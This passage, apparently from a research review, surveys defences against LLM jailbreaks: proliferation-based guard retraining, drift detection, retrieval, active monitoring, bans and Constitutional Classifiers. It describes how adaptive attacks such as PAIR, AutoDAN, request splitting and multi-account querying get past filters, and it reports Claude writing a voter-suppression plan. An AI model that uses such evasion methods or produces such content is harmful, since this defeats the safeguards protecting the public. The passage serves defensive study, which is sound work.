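To measure what proliferation adds, the researchers varied the number of imitations from none to 1,000 per strategy, starting from one observed jailbreak each time. When they had fewer than 1,000, they repeated examples until the training set was the same size, so any improvement came from the variety of the examples and not from longer training.

The guard trained only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks still let 12 percent of attacks succeed, counting the original strategies and the variants together. Training it on the full set of imitations cut this to about 1.3 percent. Attack success rates roughly halved for the regular expressions and the embedding classifier. The method that adds text to the prompt initially stopped more attacks than the guard or the regular expressions, but it hardly improved with more imitations and ended up behind the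 guard.

Using a stronger model to write the imitations helped less than writing more of them. Going from the weakest model (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) reduced the success rate of attacks on the retrained guard by about 40 percent, though some larger models did worse than smaller ones. The other methods gained little from a stronger model. A provider with a limited budget would probably do better to write more imitations with a mid-sized model than to pay for the best one.

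### Why real attacks may be harder to block

The benchmark gives the defender its first example. In practice, the provider has to detect a jailbreak before it can imitate it, and its checks will miss some jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues treated their automatic judge's verdicts as correct, although such judges also miss some harmful answers.

The researchers also chose the variants. Their PAIR variant keeps the attack and adds surface changes such as misspellings, which is a milder test than a new line of persuasion. Their many-shot variant is a longer version of the original. The results for variants therefore depend on how much the researchers changed the original attacks, and a real attacker could change them more.

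The test prompts stayed the same while the guard changed, so no attacker adapted to the updated guard. PAIR normally uses each refusal to revise its prompts, but it could not use the updated guard's refusals this way. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the response works may design attacks around it.

Under the cipher strategy, a retrained guard that can't decode a message might treat all encoded text as suspicious. This would stop the attack in Morse code, but it would also block a user who wanted to decode a harmless message. Tests on ordinary ChatGPT queries would rarely detect this problem.

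### Later tests on human attacks and live traffic

Anthropic adopted the approach for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025 with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company lists jailbreak proliferation as one way to strengthen those classifiers after someone discovers an attack. It notes that the method works less well on attacks that differ from the examples.

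Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of proliferation on attacks by people. The company took about 16,000 prompts from an earlier exercise in which testers had tried to break its classifiers, and split them in half by date. After training on imitations of the earlier half, the classifier let 0.53 percent of attacks in the later half succeed, down from 11 percent.

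In one respect this is better evidence than the benchmark, because nobody designed the later prompts as variants of the earlier ones. But some testers may have kept refining the same ideas throughout, which would make the two halves alike, and none of them was attacking the retrained classifier. The retrained classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5 percent of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9 percent before. Anthropic thinks it could reduce this by also generating harmless biology prompts for training.

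*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, updates its guard on live customer traffic. For each new jailbreak technique, staff collect at least 30 examples. Language models extract rewriting rules from these examples and apply the rules to both harmful and harmless requests, producing about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless. Because the same disguise appears on both kinds of request, the guard can't learn to treat the disguise alone as a sign of harm.

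On Sangfor's role-play test, the original guard caught 97.4 percent of attacks but also flagged 66.9 percent of harmless prompts, overreacting to role-play much as Claude v1.3 did. Sangfor's updated guard caught 97.7 percent of attacks and flagged only 1.7 percent of harmless prompts.

Ming and colleagues also tested each update on a published attack that used the same technique but contributed no training data. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that were attacks.

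| Technique | Sangfor's own test, before and after the update | Published attack, before and after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 → 96.7 | 74.8 → 94.0 |
| Role-play | 87.3 → 98.4 | 88.6 → 98.0 |
| Mathematical symbols | 68.7 → 97.0 | 77.3 → 92.4 |

The updates improved the scores on all three published attacks, which are a fairer test of generalisation than variants chosen by the defender. But some of the final scores are unexceptional. Without any of these updates, the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, a general guard, scored 97.8 on the published role-play attack, and the largest version scored 91.4 on the mathematical one.

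Training on one jailbreak technique helped much less against others. Sangfor's guard was updated five times before it was trained on mathematical symbols, twice for other jailbreak techniques and three times for new kinds of harmful content. Over those five updates, its score on mathematical symbols rose only from 58.0 to 68.7. The sixth update, which covered mathematical symbols, raised it to 97.0. This suggests that a provider needs at least a few examples from each class. Anthropic is more hopeful, citing earlier research in which defences against one category of jailbreak also worked on categories the classifier had not been trained on.

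Training on more generated data did not always improve the guard. Sangfor discards many of the prompts that its current guard classifies correctly and with confidence, and keeps all those it misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. For role-play, training on 2,235 selected prompts gave nearly the same score as training on all 4,000 (98.4 and 98.5). Keeping only the difficult prompts lowered the score to 89.4, so training still required some easy ones.

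Between April and June 2026, the system produced working updates for 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. An attacker who finds a language or code that the defender's generator handles badly can therefore evade this kind of update for longer. The system also covers only single requests and single exchanges, so it does not yet block attacks like Crescendo that build up over a conversation.

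A provider that keeps adding classes has to make sure that the guard still detects the old ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that learned ten attacks in sequence and reached a 100 percent detection rate on each when training was completed. The experiment tested each attack right after the guard had trained on it, so it doesn't show whether the guard could still detect the first attack at the end. Sangfor's figures are more informative. Its score for classical Chinese was 96.7 after the first update and 96.2 after the sixth. The company retrains from the same base model each time, using examples kept from every earlier update.

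AdaptiveGuard also shows how hard it is to detect new attacks automatically. It flags prompts that differ from those it has encountered before. When Ming and colleagues ran it on their six threats, it flagged 20 to 60 percent of the prompts for four of them and never flagged the other two, both kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language. Sangfor has people confirm each new threat before an update begins, partly to keep bad examples out of the training data. Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker who tampers with a small share of that data can make a retrained guard block harmless prompts or miss harmful ones.

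### Looking up similar attacks instead of retraining

Some defences store known attacks and retrieve the most similar ones when a prompt arrives. Peng and colleagues tried this with the guard, and Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) apply it to the main model in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*. Their system stores harmful requests with safe answers and shows the model up to four relevant pairs before it replies. The provider adds a new attack by storing examples of it.

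In a store of up to 50,000 entries, adding 8 to 16 examples of Skeleton Key or ReNeLLM was enough for the system to retrieve the right kind almost every time. Retrieving them did not always stop the attack. The table gives average attack success rates on three open models after the researchers added 100 examples of each attack. The fixed examples in the middle column were the same for every prompt.

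| Attack | No defence | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Marathi | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |

With retrieval, Skeleton Key still succeeded about a fifth of the time overall and 32.6 percent of the time on one of the models, Qwen. Peng and colleagues' retrained guard achieved larger reductions from a single example of each strategy, though the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. The retrieval system offered some protection against attacks missing from its store. When its store held only plain harmful requests and refusals, the system cut PAIR's success rate from 33.3 to 15.9 percent.

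Chen and colleagues argue that retrieval takes fewer resources than repeated retraining. It does save work at each update, but it adds text to every user's prompt. In their test, adding four retrieved examples raised the total running time from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds and nearly doubled memory use. Retraining a small guard may also be less work than they suggest, since Anthropic reports that it can build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours.

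*Retrieval-Augmented Defense*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, uses a database of known attacks for detection, to help infer the harmful request behind a prompt. The method is also meant to let the provider adjust the balance between safety and usefulness without retraining.

A library can also hold descriptions of techniques. *GuardrailAgent* has a language model summarise newly published jailbreak research into short entries on how each attack works. A prompt that doesn't closely match any stored jailbreak gets a second check against these entries. A description could cover wordings that no stored example resembles. A provider can also write one as soon as a paper appears, before anyone uses the attack on its service.

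The system detected 93.9 percent of attacks on one target model, compared with 72.0 percent for Llama Guard 4. It detected every prompt that used the AIM template, as expected for a system that stores public jailbreaks. It was less effective against attacks that write new prompts for each request, such as PAIR. It detected between 70.0 and 76.9 percent of PAIR prompts, depending on the target, while Llama Guard 4 detected between 48.7 and 66.9 percent. The system also checks the model's answers, so the technique summaries may account for only part of these results.

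GuardrailAgent can also learn from its misses by storing prompts that got past the first check but produced a suspicious answer. It doesn't write imitations of these prompts. Starting with no stored knowledge, it raised its average detection rate from 3.3 to 80.0 percent after about 90 attack prompts. That number of attacks is workable when each one does little harm, but far too high if a single success could be disastrous.

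### When a quick patch is enough

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks will succeed before the provider reacts, so their method suits cases where each success does limited damage. It is also more useful when causing serious harm takes a long series of answers, because the provider then has time to block the jailbreak partway through. People may try a new jailbreak on mild requests first, which would give the provider an early warning. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may be inadequate if one answer is enough to cause great harm.

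Anthropic assumes that someone with basic scientific training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a biological weapon. It also expects a highly effective universal jailbreak for models with these protections to be publicly available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. A person who needed steady help for a month would then have access on perhaps three to six days, while someone who could get everything they needed in one afternoon would need only one of those days. Anthropic acknowledges that a short session might produce a useful plan, but considers sustained help much more likely to matter.

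The estimate of one day in five to ten is a forecast, and it covers only public jailbreaks. Anthropic thinks an attacker is unlikely to find or buy a private one well before the company learns of it, because it rewards people who report jailbreaks and monitors black markets. Peng and colleagues expect monitoring to work best if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to attackers'. Sellers who hide their jailbreaks inside a paid service weaken that assumption, and the model provider can't begin proliferation until it has an example to imitate.

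## Keeping the block current as jailbreaks change

A guard is trained on jailbreaks the provider has already collected, but attackers keep changing their wording and methods, which researchers call drift. Harmless use drifts too, as people find new things to ask a chatbot for. A guard can therefore become less accurate without anyone altering it. Testing it on the old templates won't reveal the decline, because it still recognises those.

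Piet and colleagues built the JailbreaksOverTime dataset to measure how changes in jailbreaks affect detectors. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated from February to December 2023. The researchers trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent within nine months.

### Reconstructing ten months of attacks

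Providers don't publish their users' prompts, so the researchers approximated real traffic. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated uses of 76 templates from JailbreakChat. The Internet Archive saved 188 copies of the site's data, which show how many votes each template had on different dates. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks at random. About half the draws imitate novices, who choose templates in proportion to their total votes. The rest imitate experienced users, who choose the templates gaining votes fastest.

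Most of the other jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' collection. Piet and colleagues relabelled the collection by hand and kept only about 900 prompts, discarding many role-play stories that would not work with an arbitrary payload. They then gave each template that lacked a payload its own harmful request, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising a few requests.

The simulation makes the measured drift hard to apply to a real service. The JailbreakChat templates appear about 40 times each on average, always in the same wording, so a detector that has learned one copy should easily catch the others. Real users often edit the templates they copy, which could make drift faster. The researchers also treated each template as new on the day its votes peaked, so the data leave out the early period when few people knew about it.

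### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Paying people to label every new prompt so the detector can be retrained each week would cost too much on a busy service, so Piet and colleagues had the detector do the labelling. People label only the first month of prompts. The detector trained on that month then labels the next week's prompts, and the system adds them to the training set as if every label were correct. The system then trains a new detector on the enlarged set to label the following week's prompts, and the cycle repeats.

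At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the unchanged detector missed about 4 percent of jailbreaks over the whole period. Retraining the detector weekly on its own labels cut this to 0.3 percent, the same as retraining on human labels.

Retraining the detector on prompts it has labelled itself works when each new jailbreak resembles an earlier one. If someone renames the DAN character and rewrites a few of its rules, the current detector can still recognise the prompt and label it a jailbreak. The next detector learns the new wording from that example, so it can recognise versions that differ a little more from the original. But if people switch to a technique the detector can't recognise, it labels their prompts harmless, and retraining on those labels teaches the next detector to let the technique through.

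The method also fails when the first detector is too weak to label well. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

| Prompts labelled by people at the start | Retraining | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
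| One week | Every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |

Retraining the detector with only a week of human labels seems to have made it slightly worse. The researchers ran most of these tests once, and the unchanged detector's results varied by about two percentage points between runs in the main experiment, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The advantage of human labels is more consistent.

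Attempts to save money also reduced the benefit. When the researchers retrained the detector only on the half of the data where it was least confident, it missed 2.2 percent of jailbreaks, about the same as without retraining. That fits Sangfor's finding that its guard needed easy examples as well as difficult ones. A smaller model, TinyLlama, missed 5.4 percent with its own labels and 0.3 percent with human ones. Using all the data also has a drawback, because the training set grows every week.

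False alarms may be a bigger problem on a real service. JailbreaksOverTime has about one jailbreak for every five harmless queries, so mislabelling 0.1 percent of the harmless ones would add about 20 false jailbreaks to nearly 3,900 real ones. Jailbreaks are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so false alarms would make up far more of the prompts the detector labelled as jailbreaks, and retraining could teach it to block more prompts like them. The experiments don't test this. A provider could reduce the risk by having people check the flagged prompts.

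### Testing what a template unlocks

To find unfamiliar jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues also tested what prompts do, whatever their wording. They call this active monitoring, and it has four steps:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's answer to each prompt. The system investigates further only if the answer looks harmful.
2. A language model separates the prompt into a template and a payload. It did this correctly 95 percent of the time.
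3. The system inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small model. The researchers had chosen requests that this model refuses when nobody uses a jailbreak.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the template a jailbreak.

The system counts kinds of harm because a count of harmful answers could be misleading. Given a long prompt written for one purpose, the small model may answer the original request instead of the inserted one. Ten such answers would all be harmful but would contain only one kind of harm.

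At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, active monitoring missed 4.1 percent of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, while the retrained detector missed only 0.2 percent of all jailbreaks. Active monitoring did much better than the detector on two attacks missing from the dataset, GCG and AutoDAN (apparently Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues' method). It caught 79 percent of the GCG prompts that obtained harmful answers and 51 percent of the AutoDAN ones, while the retrained detector caught 14 and 10 percent.

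A trained detector that recognised almost every human-written template in the dataset missed nine in ten of the successful machine-written prompts from AutoDAN. Its training data included no AutoDAN prompts, though, and Peng and colleagues' experiments suggest that a guard retrained on a few of them might do much better.

Active monitoring can supply those examples, but only after the model has given at least one harmful answer. It also tests templates on Mistral-7B, a small open model, so it could miss a jailbreak that only a more capable model can follow, such as one in a difficult cipher. Some of its false alarms came from harmful requests that Mistral-7B would answer without a jailbreak. Others came from harmless text containing words such as "wound".

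Retraining and active monitoring work better together. Active monitoring caught three-quarters of the jailbreaks that escaped the retrained detector and obtained a harmful answer. If analysts corrected the labels on those cases before the next retraining, the detector would not learn to treat an unfamiliar technique as harmless.

### The comparison with antivirus software

Piet and colleagues compare jailbreak detectors with antivirus software, which blocks known malicious programs and, its makers hope, some new ones. Antivirus companies don't expect their lists to ever be complete, so they keep collecting samples and sending out updates. Their products can be useful even though some attacks succeed before an update arrives.

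A chatbot provider that runs the guard on its own servers can protect all its users at once, whereas an antivirus update has to reach each customer's computer. The provider can also update a separate guard much more often than the main model. Piet and colleagues say that safety training often lags months or more behind the latest jailbreaks because retraining a large model is slow and expensive.

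Changing a jailbreak takes less skill than changing malware. Someone who alters a malicious program has to keep it working, while anyone can reword a paragraph. Rewording can weaken a jailbreak, but the writer can test the new version by sending it to the chatbot.

### Attacks that the 2023 data leave out

The low miss rates apply to universal jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and sent as single messages in 2023. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to get around it. Jailbreaks that develop over a conversation may drift differently, and they remain a problem. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* that a prolonged exchange led Claude Opus 4.6 to write an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting. A detector that examines each message separately might not flag any message in such an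 exchange.

Weekly retraining is also too slow to interrupt a program such as PAIR, which can find a jailbreak in under a minute. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) describe a defence that updates during an attack. A small model rewrites each prompt before the main model receives it. If the main model refuses, the system treats the prompt as harmful and adjusts the small model to make refusals of similar prompts more likely. In the experiments, the system updated the small model after every five prompts.

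Kaneko and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o mini with Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN. The attack succeeded 67 percent of the time with no defence, 40 percent with rewriting alone and 23 percent with rewriting and updates, as judged by Llama Guard. Llama Guard misses many harmful answers, so the true rates may be higher, but the success rate on a rule-based measure also fell from 33 to 21 percent when the updates were on.

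This defence learns from refusals, so it learns nothing from an attack that succeeds on the first try. If the model wrongly refuses a harmless prompt, training on that refusal reinforces the mistake. Kaneko and colleagues mix earlier harmful and harmless examples into each update, which should limit this problem.

### How many attempts succeed before the block

The cost of a slow update depends on how many people use the jailbreak in the meantime. A simple estimate is

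$$E=n\times p\times d$$

where *n* is the number of attempts per day, *p* is the share that succeed and *d* is the number of days from the jailbreak's first use until the block takes effect. The inputs below are illustrative and don't come from any provider's data.

Suppose people try a new template 200 times a day and 30 percent of attempts succeed. If the provider takes 14 days to block the template, 840 attempts succeed in that time, compared with 120 if it takes 2 days.

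Few blocks are perfect, so some attempts will also succeed after the block starts. Suppose people keep trying at the same rate until 90 days after the template's first use. Following the 14-day delay, a block that misses 5.5 percent of attempts would let about 250 more succeed, while one that misses 0.3 percent would let through about 14. With the better block, almost all the successes happen before it starts, so the provider would gain more from acting a day sooner than from improving the detector further.

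The estimate assumes constant use, but templates usually take time to spread. Suppose people make 20 attempts a day in the first week and 380 a day in the second. The two-week total is still 840 successes, but only 42 of them occur in the first week. Blocking the template after seven days would prevent 95 percent of the successes, compared with half if use were constant. A provider that watches small forums can benefit from this slow start.

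The delay includes the time to find the jailbreak, decide how to respond, and build and test the update. Weekly retraining adds an average of three and a half days if jailbreaks arrive at random times during the week. Anthropic says it can build and evaluate a classifier within a few hours, so for such a company, most of the delay probably comes from finding the jailbreak and deciding how to respond. In Shen and colleagues' data, templates took an average of 23 days to reach websites. In the constant-use example, a provider that learned of the template 23 days late would already have allowed 1,380 successes.

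The number of successes doesn't measure harm by itself, so a provider should make separate estimates for different kinds of request.

### How quickly companies respond

Public records rarely give enough dates to calculate the delay between a jailbreak's first use and its blocking. One catalogue entry from 0DIN (2025), whose reward programme Mozilla founded in 2024, covers a jailbreak that worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.1 Opus. It gives a disclosure date of August 19, 2025, but not when people started using the jailbreak or when Anthropic blocked it, if it did.

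Some reports do lead to a fix. The software developer Simon Willison describes research into a flaw that let attackers recover a model's hidden reasoning. The researchers said every provider acknowledged their report and the same attacks later stopped working. That flaw depended partly on several models sharing an encryption key, which is a more specific problem than a model's willingness to follow a fictional scenario.

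The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) gives a clearer timeline. The center, based at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports of security flaws to the companies responsible and later publishes them. One of the two jailbreaks, Inception, places one fictional scenario inside another. Almost the same wording worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

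The center notified Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on March 6, 2025, and published its note 50 days later. Meta had 38 days' notice and X had 17. The center wrote that various affected companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but did not say when any of them had done so. The note includes a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, written three weeks after it was notified. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections.

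iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a December 5 report from the Greek technology site, suggests that the problem may have lasted much longer for Claude. According to the report, the researcher behind the Inception jailbreak tried it again a few days before Anthropic's stock market listing in November, and the same prompts still worked, although Anthropic had marked his reports as resolved. He also says that the company did not reply to his messages about it and that even the most basic blacklist would have stopped the jailbreak.

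The Greek report says that the researcher described the jailbreaks in July, when Dave Kuszmar's article appeared in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) summarises that article. The CERT Coordination Center, which credits Kuszmar with reporting the Inception jailbreak, had notified Anthropic of it about 20 months before the November test. If the jailbreak worked throughout, the delay in blocking it was more than 600 days.

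The evidence for that is one researcher's account, and there are other possible explanations. Anthropic may have blocked Inception in 2025 and then released a newer model on which it worked again. It may also have protected one product but missed another, or marked the report as resolved without blocking the jailbreak. Rerunning the original prompts on each new model and product, and recording the dates, would distinguish between these possibilities. If the exact wording still worked, machine-written variants did not cause the failure, because even exact matching could have stopped it.

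## Attackers who adapt to the block

Researchers usually test a jailbreak defence on a fixed set of prompts that people wrote before the defence existed. A real attacker can watch a prompt fail, change it and try again, and needs only one version that works.

If a filter misses 1 percent of new jailbreaks, a fixed test will show an attack success rate of 1 percent. But if someone sends 100 different jailbreaks, each with a 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. After 300, it is 95 percent. An attacker who learns from each refusal, as programs like PAIR do, should need fewer. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of filters that stopped every fixed attack on one group of harmful requests, but an attack designed for those filters succeeded on 71 percent of the same requests.

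### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

The researchers used four families of attack. Gradient methods use a model's internals to estimate which changes to a prompt would help. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model on the results of its own attempts. In search methods, a language model keeps revising the most promising prompts. In the fourth, people write the attacks themselves. For each defence, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand.

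Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten deal with prompt injection, so their failures are less direct evidence about blocking jailbreaks.

Three of the defences work by changing the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1 percent of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The exception was GPT-5 Mini, where the search attack succeeded 47 and 69 percent of the time, but it succeeded only 75 percent of the time on that model with no defence. RPO adds a protective prompt that an optimiser has tuned against known attacks. An attack using reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98 percent of the time, and a gradient-based attack succeeded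 96 percent of the time.

Three other defences train the model itself on examples of attacks. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tested against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Meta SecAlign let through 2 percent of fixed attacks but 96 percent of those from the search program. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Training gave meaningful protection there only when it included a continuous search for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack covered by the search. Peng and colleagues' retrained guard may have the same weakness, because no attacker had a chance to adapt to it.

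Filter models are the closest of these defences to a blocklist. Three of the four were trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, while Google keeps the design of the fourth, Model Armor, private. The table shows how well they protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. The known template is a single prompt injection from the benchmark, and the last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the system completed.

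| Filter | Known template succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped the known template every time, as a good blocklist would, but the search attack still succeeded in 71 percent of scenarios. PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the system completed. On GPT-5 Mini, the known template never worked even without a filter, so a tester who tried only that template would have had no reason to add one. The search attack succeeded on that model 75 percent of the time.

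None of the 12 defences compares prompts with a stored list of templates, but an attacker who can find wordings that a trained filter misses should be able to evade a list that matches exact text even more easily. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

People did better than the search program. More than 500 took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and in every scenario at least one of them succeeded. The program succeeded in 69 percent of the 29 scenarios it attempted, while the best person to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75 percent. Most of the contestants' individual attempts failed. In the challenge that used Prompt Guard, between 1.0 and 23.8 percent of submissions succeeded, depending on the model.

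### Query limits and account bans

A provider could object that the study gave attackers large computing budgets and tested each defence by itself. A commercial service can run several defences together, limit the number of prompts an account sends, and ban accounts that keep triggering its filters.

Nasr and colleagues allowed large budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They argue that a defence that fails after a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors isn't secure in the way that good encryption is. That is a reasonable standard for claiming security, but a provider also needs to know how many people could carry out the attack.

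The search attack didn't need many queries when it succeeded. Across all the combinations of model and defence, the median number before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, excluding scenarios in which the attack failed within its limit of 800 queries. In the filter tests, the program also received the filter's confidence score, which a provider would normally hide, so attacks on a real service might take longer.

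Some tests combined defences by putting a filter in front of the model trained with Meta SecAlign. The attack succeeded 96 percent of the time against that model alone. Adding one of four filters reduced the success rate to between 64 and 95 percent, depending on the filter, and raised the median number of queries from 37 to between 54 and 93.

The objection about bans is stronger, but its force depends on the filter, since bans add a great deal to a strong filter and little to a weak one. Suppose a provider bans an account after ten attempted attacks. Someone who needs 46 attempts, the median for PIGuard, can succeed with five accounts. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports a much longer automated attack on stronger classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed. The institute, a British government body that tests AI safeguards, needed about 660,000 queries for Anthropic's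 and 800,000 for OpenAI's. The attacks cost only about $330 and $210, but if every query counted towards a ban, even the shorter one would require 66,000 accounts. UK AISI used accounts exempt from bans and acknowledges that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned.

A strong filter also makes it easier to ban people fairly. If a filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless prompts and ten flags lead to a ban, about 54 percent of users who send 1,000 harmless prompts will lose their accounts. If it wrongly flags only 0.05 percent, almost none will, as long as errors are random. Real errors are more likely to affect people whose work resembles the forbidden topic, such as chemists, so a provider would still need someone to review bans.

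Bans do little against a person who copies a finished jailbreak, since that person may need only one query. Jailbreaks also often carry over between models, so an attacker can develop one on another company's model or on a private computer and get it working there before trying it on the protected service.

UK AISI recommends that providers look for patterns across all their traffic to catch attackers who spread their work over many accounts. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani et al., 2026) tests a system that does this. The system groups queries with similar embeddings, regardless of who sent them. Once a group has five queries, a second language model judges whether the group as a whole is an attack. If it is, the system blocks every later query that falls into the group.

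The defense worked well against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. It cut PAIR's success rate from 80 to 9 percent and that of UK AISI's attack from 77 percent to zero. But when the researchers adapted the attacks to keep their queries from being grouped, PAIR succeeded on every request and UK AISI's attack on 97 percent. When they instead misled the model that judges the groups, both attacks succeeded every time. They also found that an attacker could make the system block harmless questions on a chosen topic, which could force a provider to switch it off.

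In these experiments, an attack succeeded if it got a harmful request past the classifiers, whether or not a model would have answered it. The attackers could send thousands of queries per request, and up to 250,000 in the longer attack. The defender had no information about accounts, so the results don't show how well grouping would work with bans. Sabolić and colleagues still consider the approach promising.

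### Screening for forbidden content

Anthropic's classifiers, which took UK AISI 660,000 queries to beat, look for forbidden content instead of known templates. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how the company built the first version. It begins with a constitution, which is a written policy listing the kinds of content that the system should allow or block. In an example about chemical weapons, the policy allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The company then trains the classifiers in three steps:

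1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover the policy's categories, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. A language model also writes new attacks based on descriptions of known ones.
3. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results, together with a collection of ordinary harmless text. One checks the prompt. The other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

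Known jailbreaks are still useful for training the classifiers, because training examples can be wrapped in them. The classifiers should block an answer that gives forbidden instructions whatever template produced it, even a new one, but they protect only against what the policy covers. The main version covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a DAN prompt with a payload about fraud would be outside its scope. A provider that wants to stop DAN for every payload needs either a much broader policy or a separate block on the template.

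To test the classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for each report. About 183 actively participated, for an estimated total of 4,720 hours (plausible range roughly 3,200 to 7,400). A jailbreak counted as universal if it obtained answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports achieved this, although nine obtained answers to more than six of the questions. Participants tried DAN-style templates among many other methods. Sharma and colleagues note that the successful attacks included no well-known universal jailbreaks, and that the best reports mostly exploited the grading, for example by obtaining very long answers.

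The version that people attacked was too strict for everyday use, because it would have refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic then built an improved version with a policy on chemical weapons. The new version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 percent more computation. On software-generated prompts, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 percent to less than 5 percent.

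The thousands of hours of human testing and the low refusal rate therefore apply to different systems. Anthropic tested the improved version on a fixed set of prompts, the kind of test Nasr and colleagues criticise. The prompts included new jailbreaks and some designed to get around classifiers, but nobody adapted attacks to the improved version during the test.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that fixes two weaknesses. Attackers had found ways to split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and to disguise an answer so that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. Two of these attacks also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2 percent, one to 32.3 percent and the other to 49 percent. The large difference between them suggests that attackers could find others that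 reduce the model's performance less.

Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. This made attacks harder but took 50 percent more computation than the earlier design. Anthropic then reduced the computation by checking conversations in two stages, with a lightweight classifier passing suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity, which sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage.

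The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
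| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

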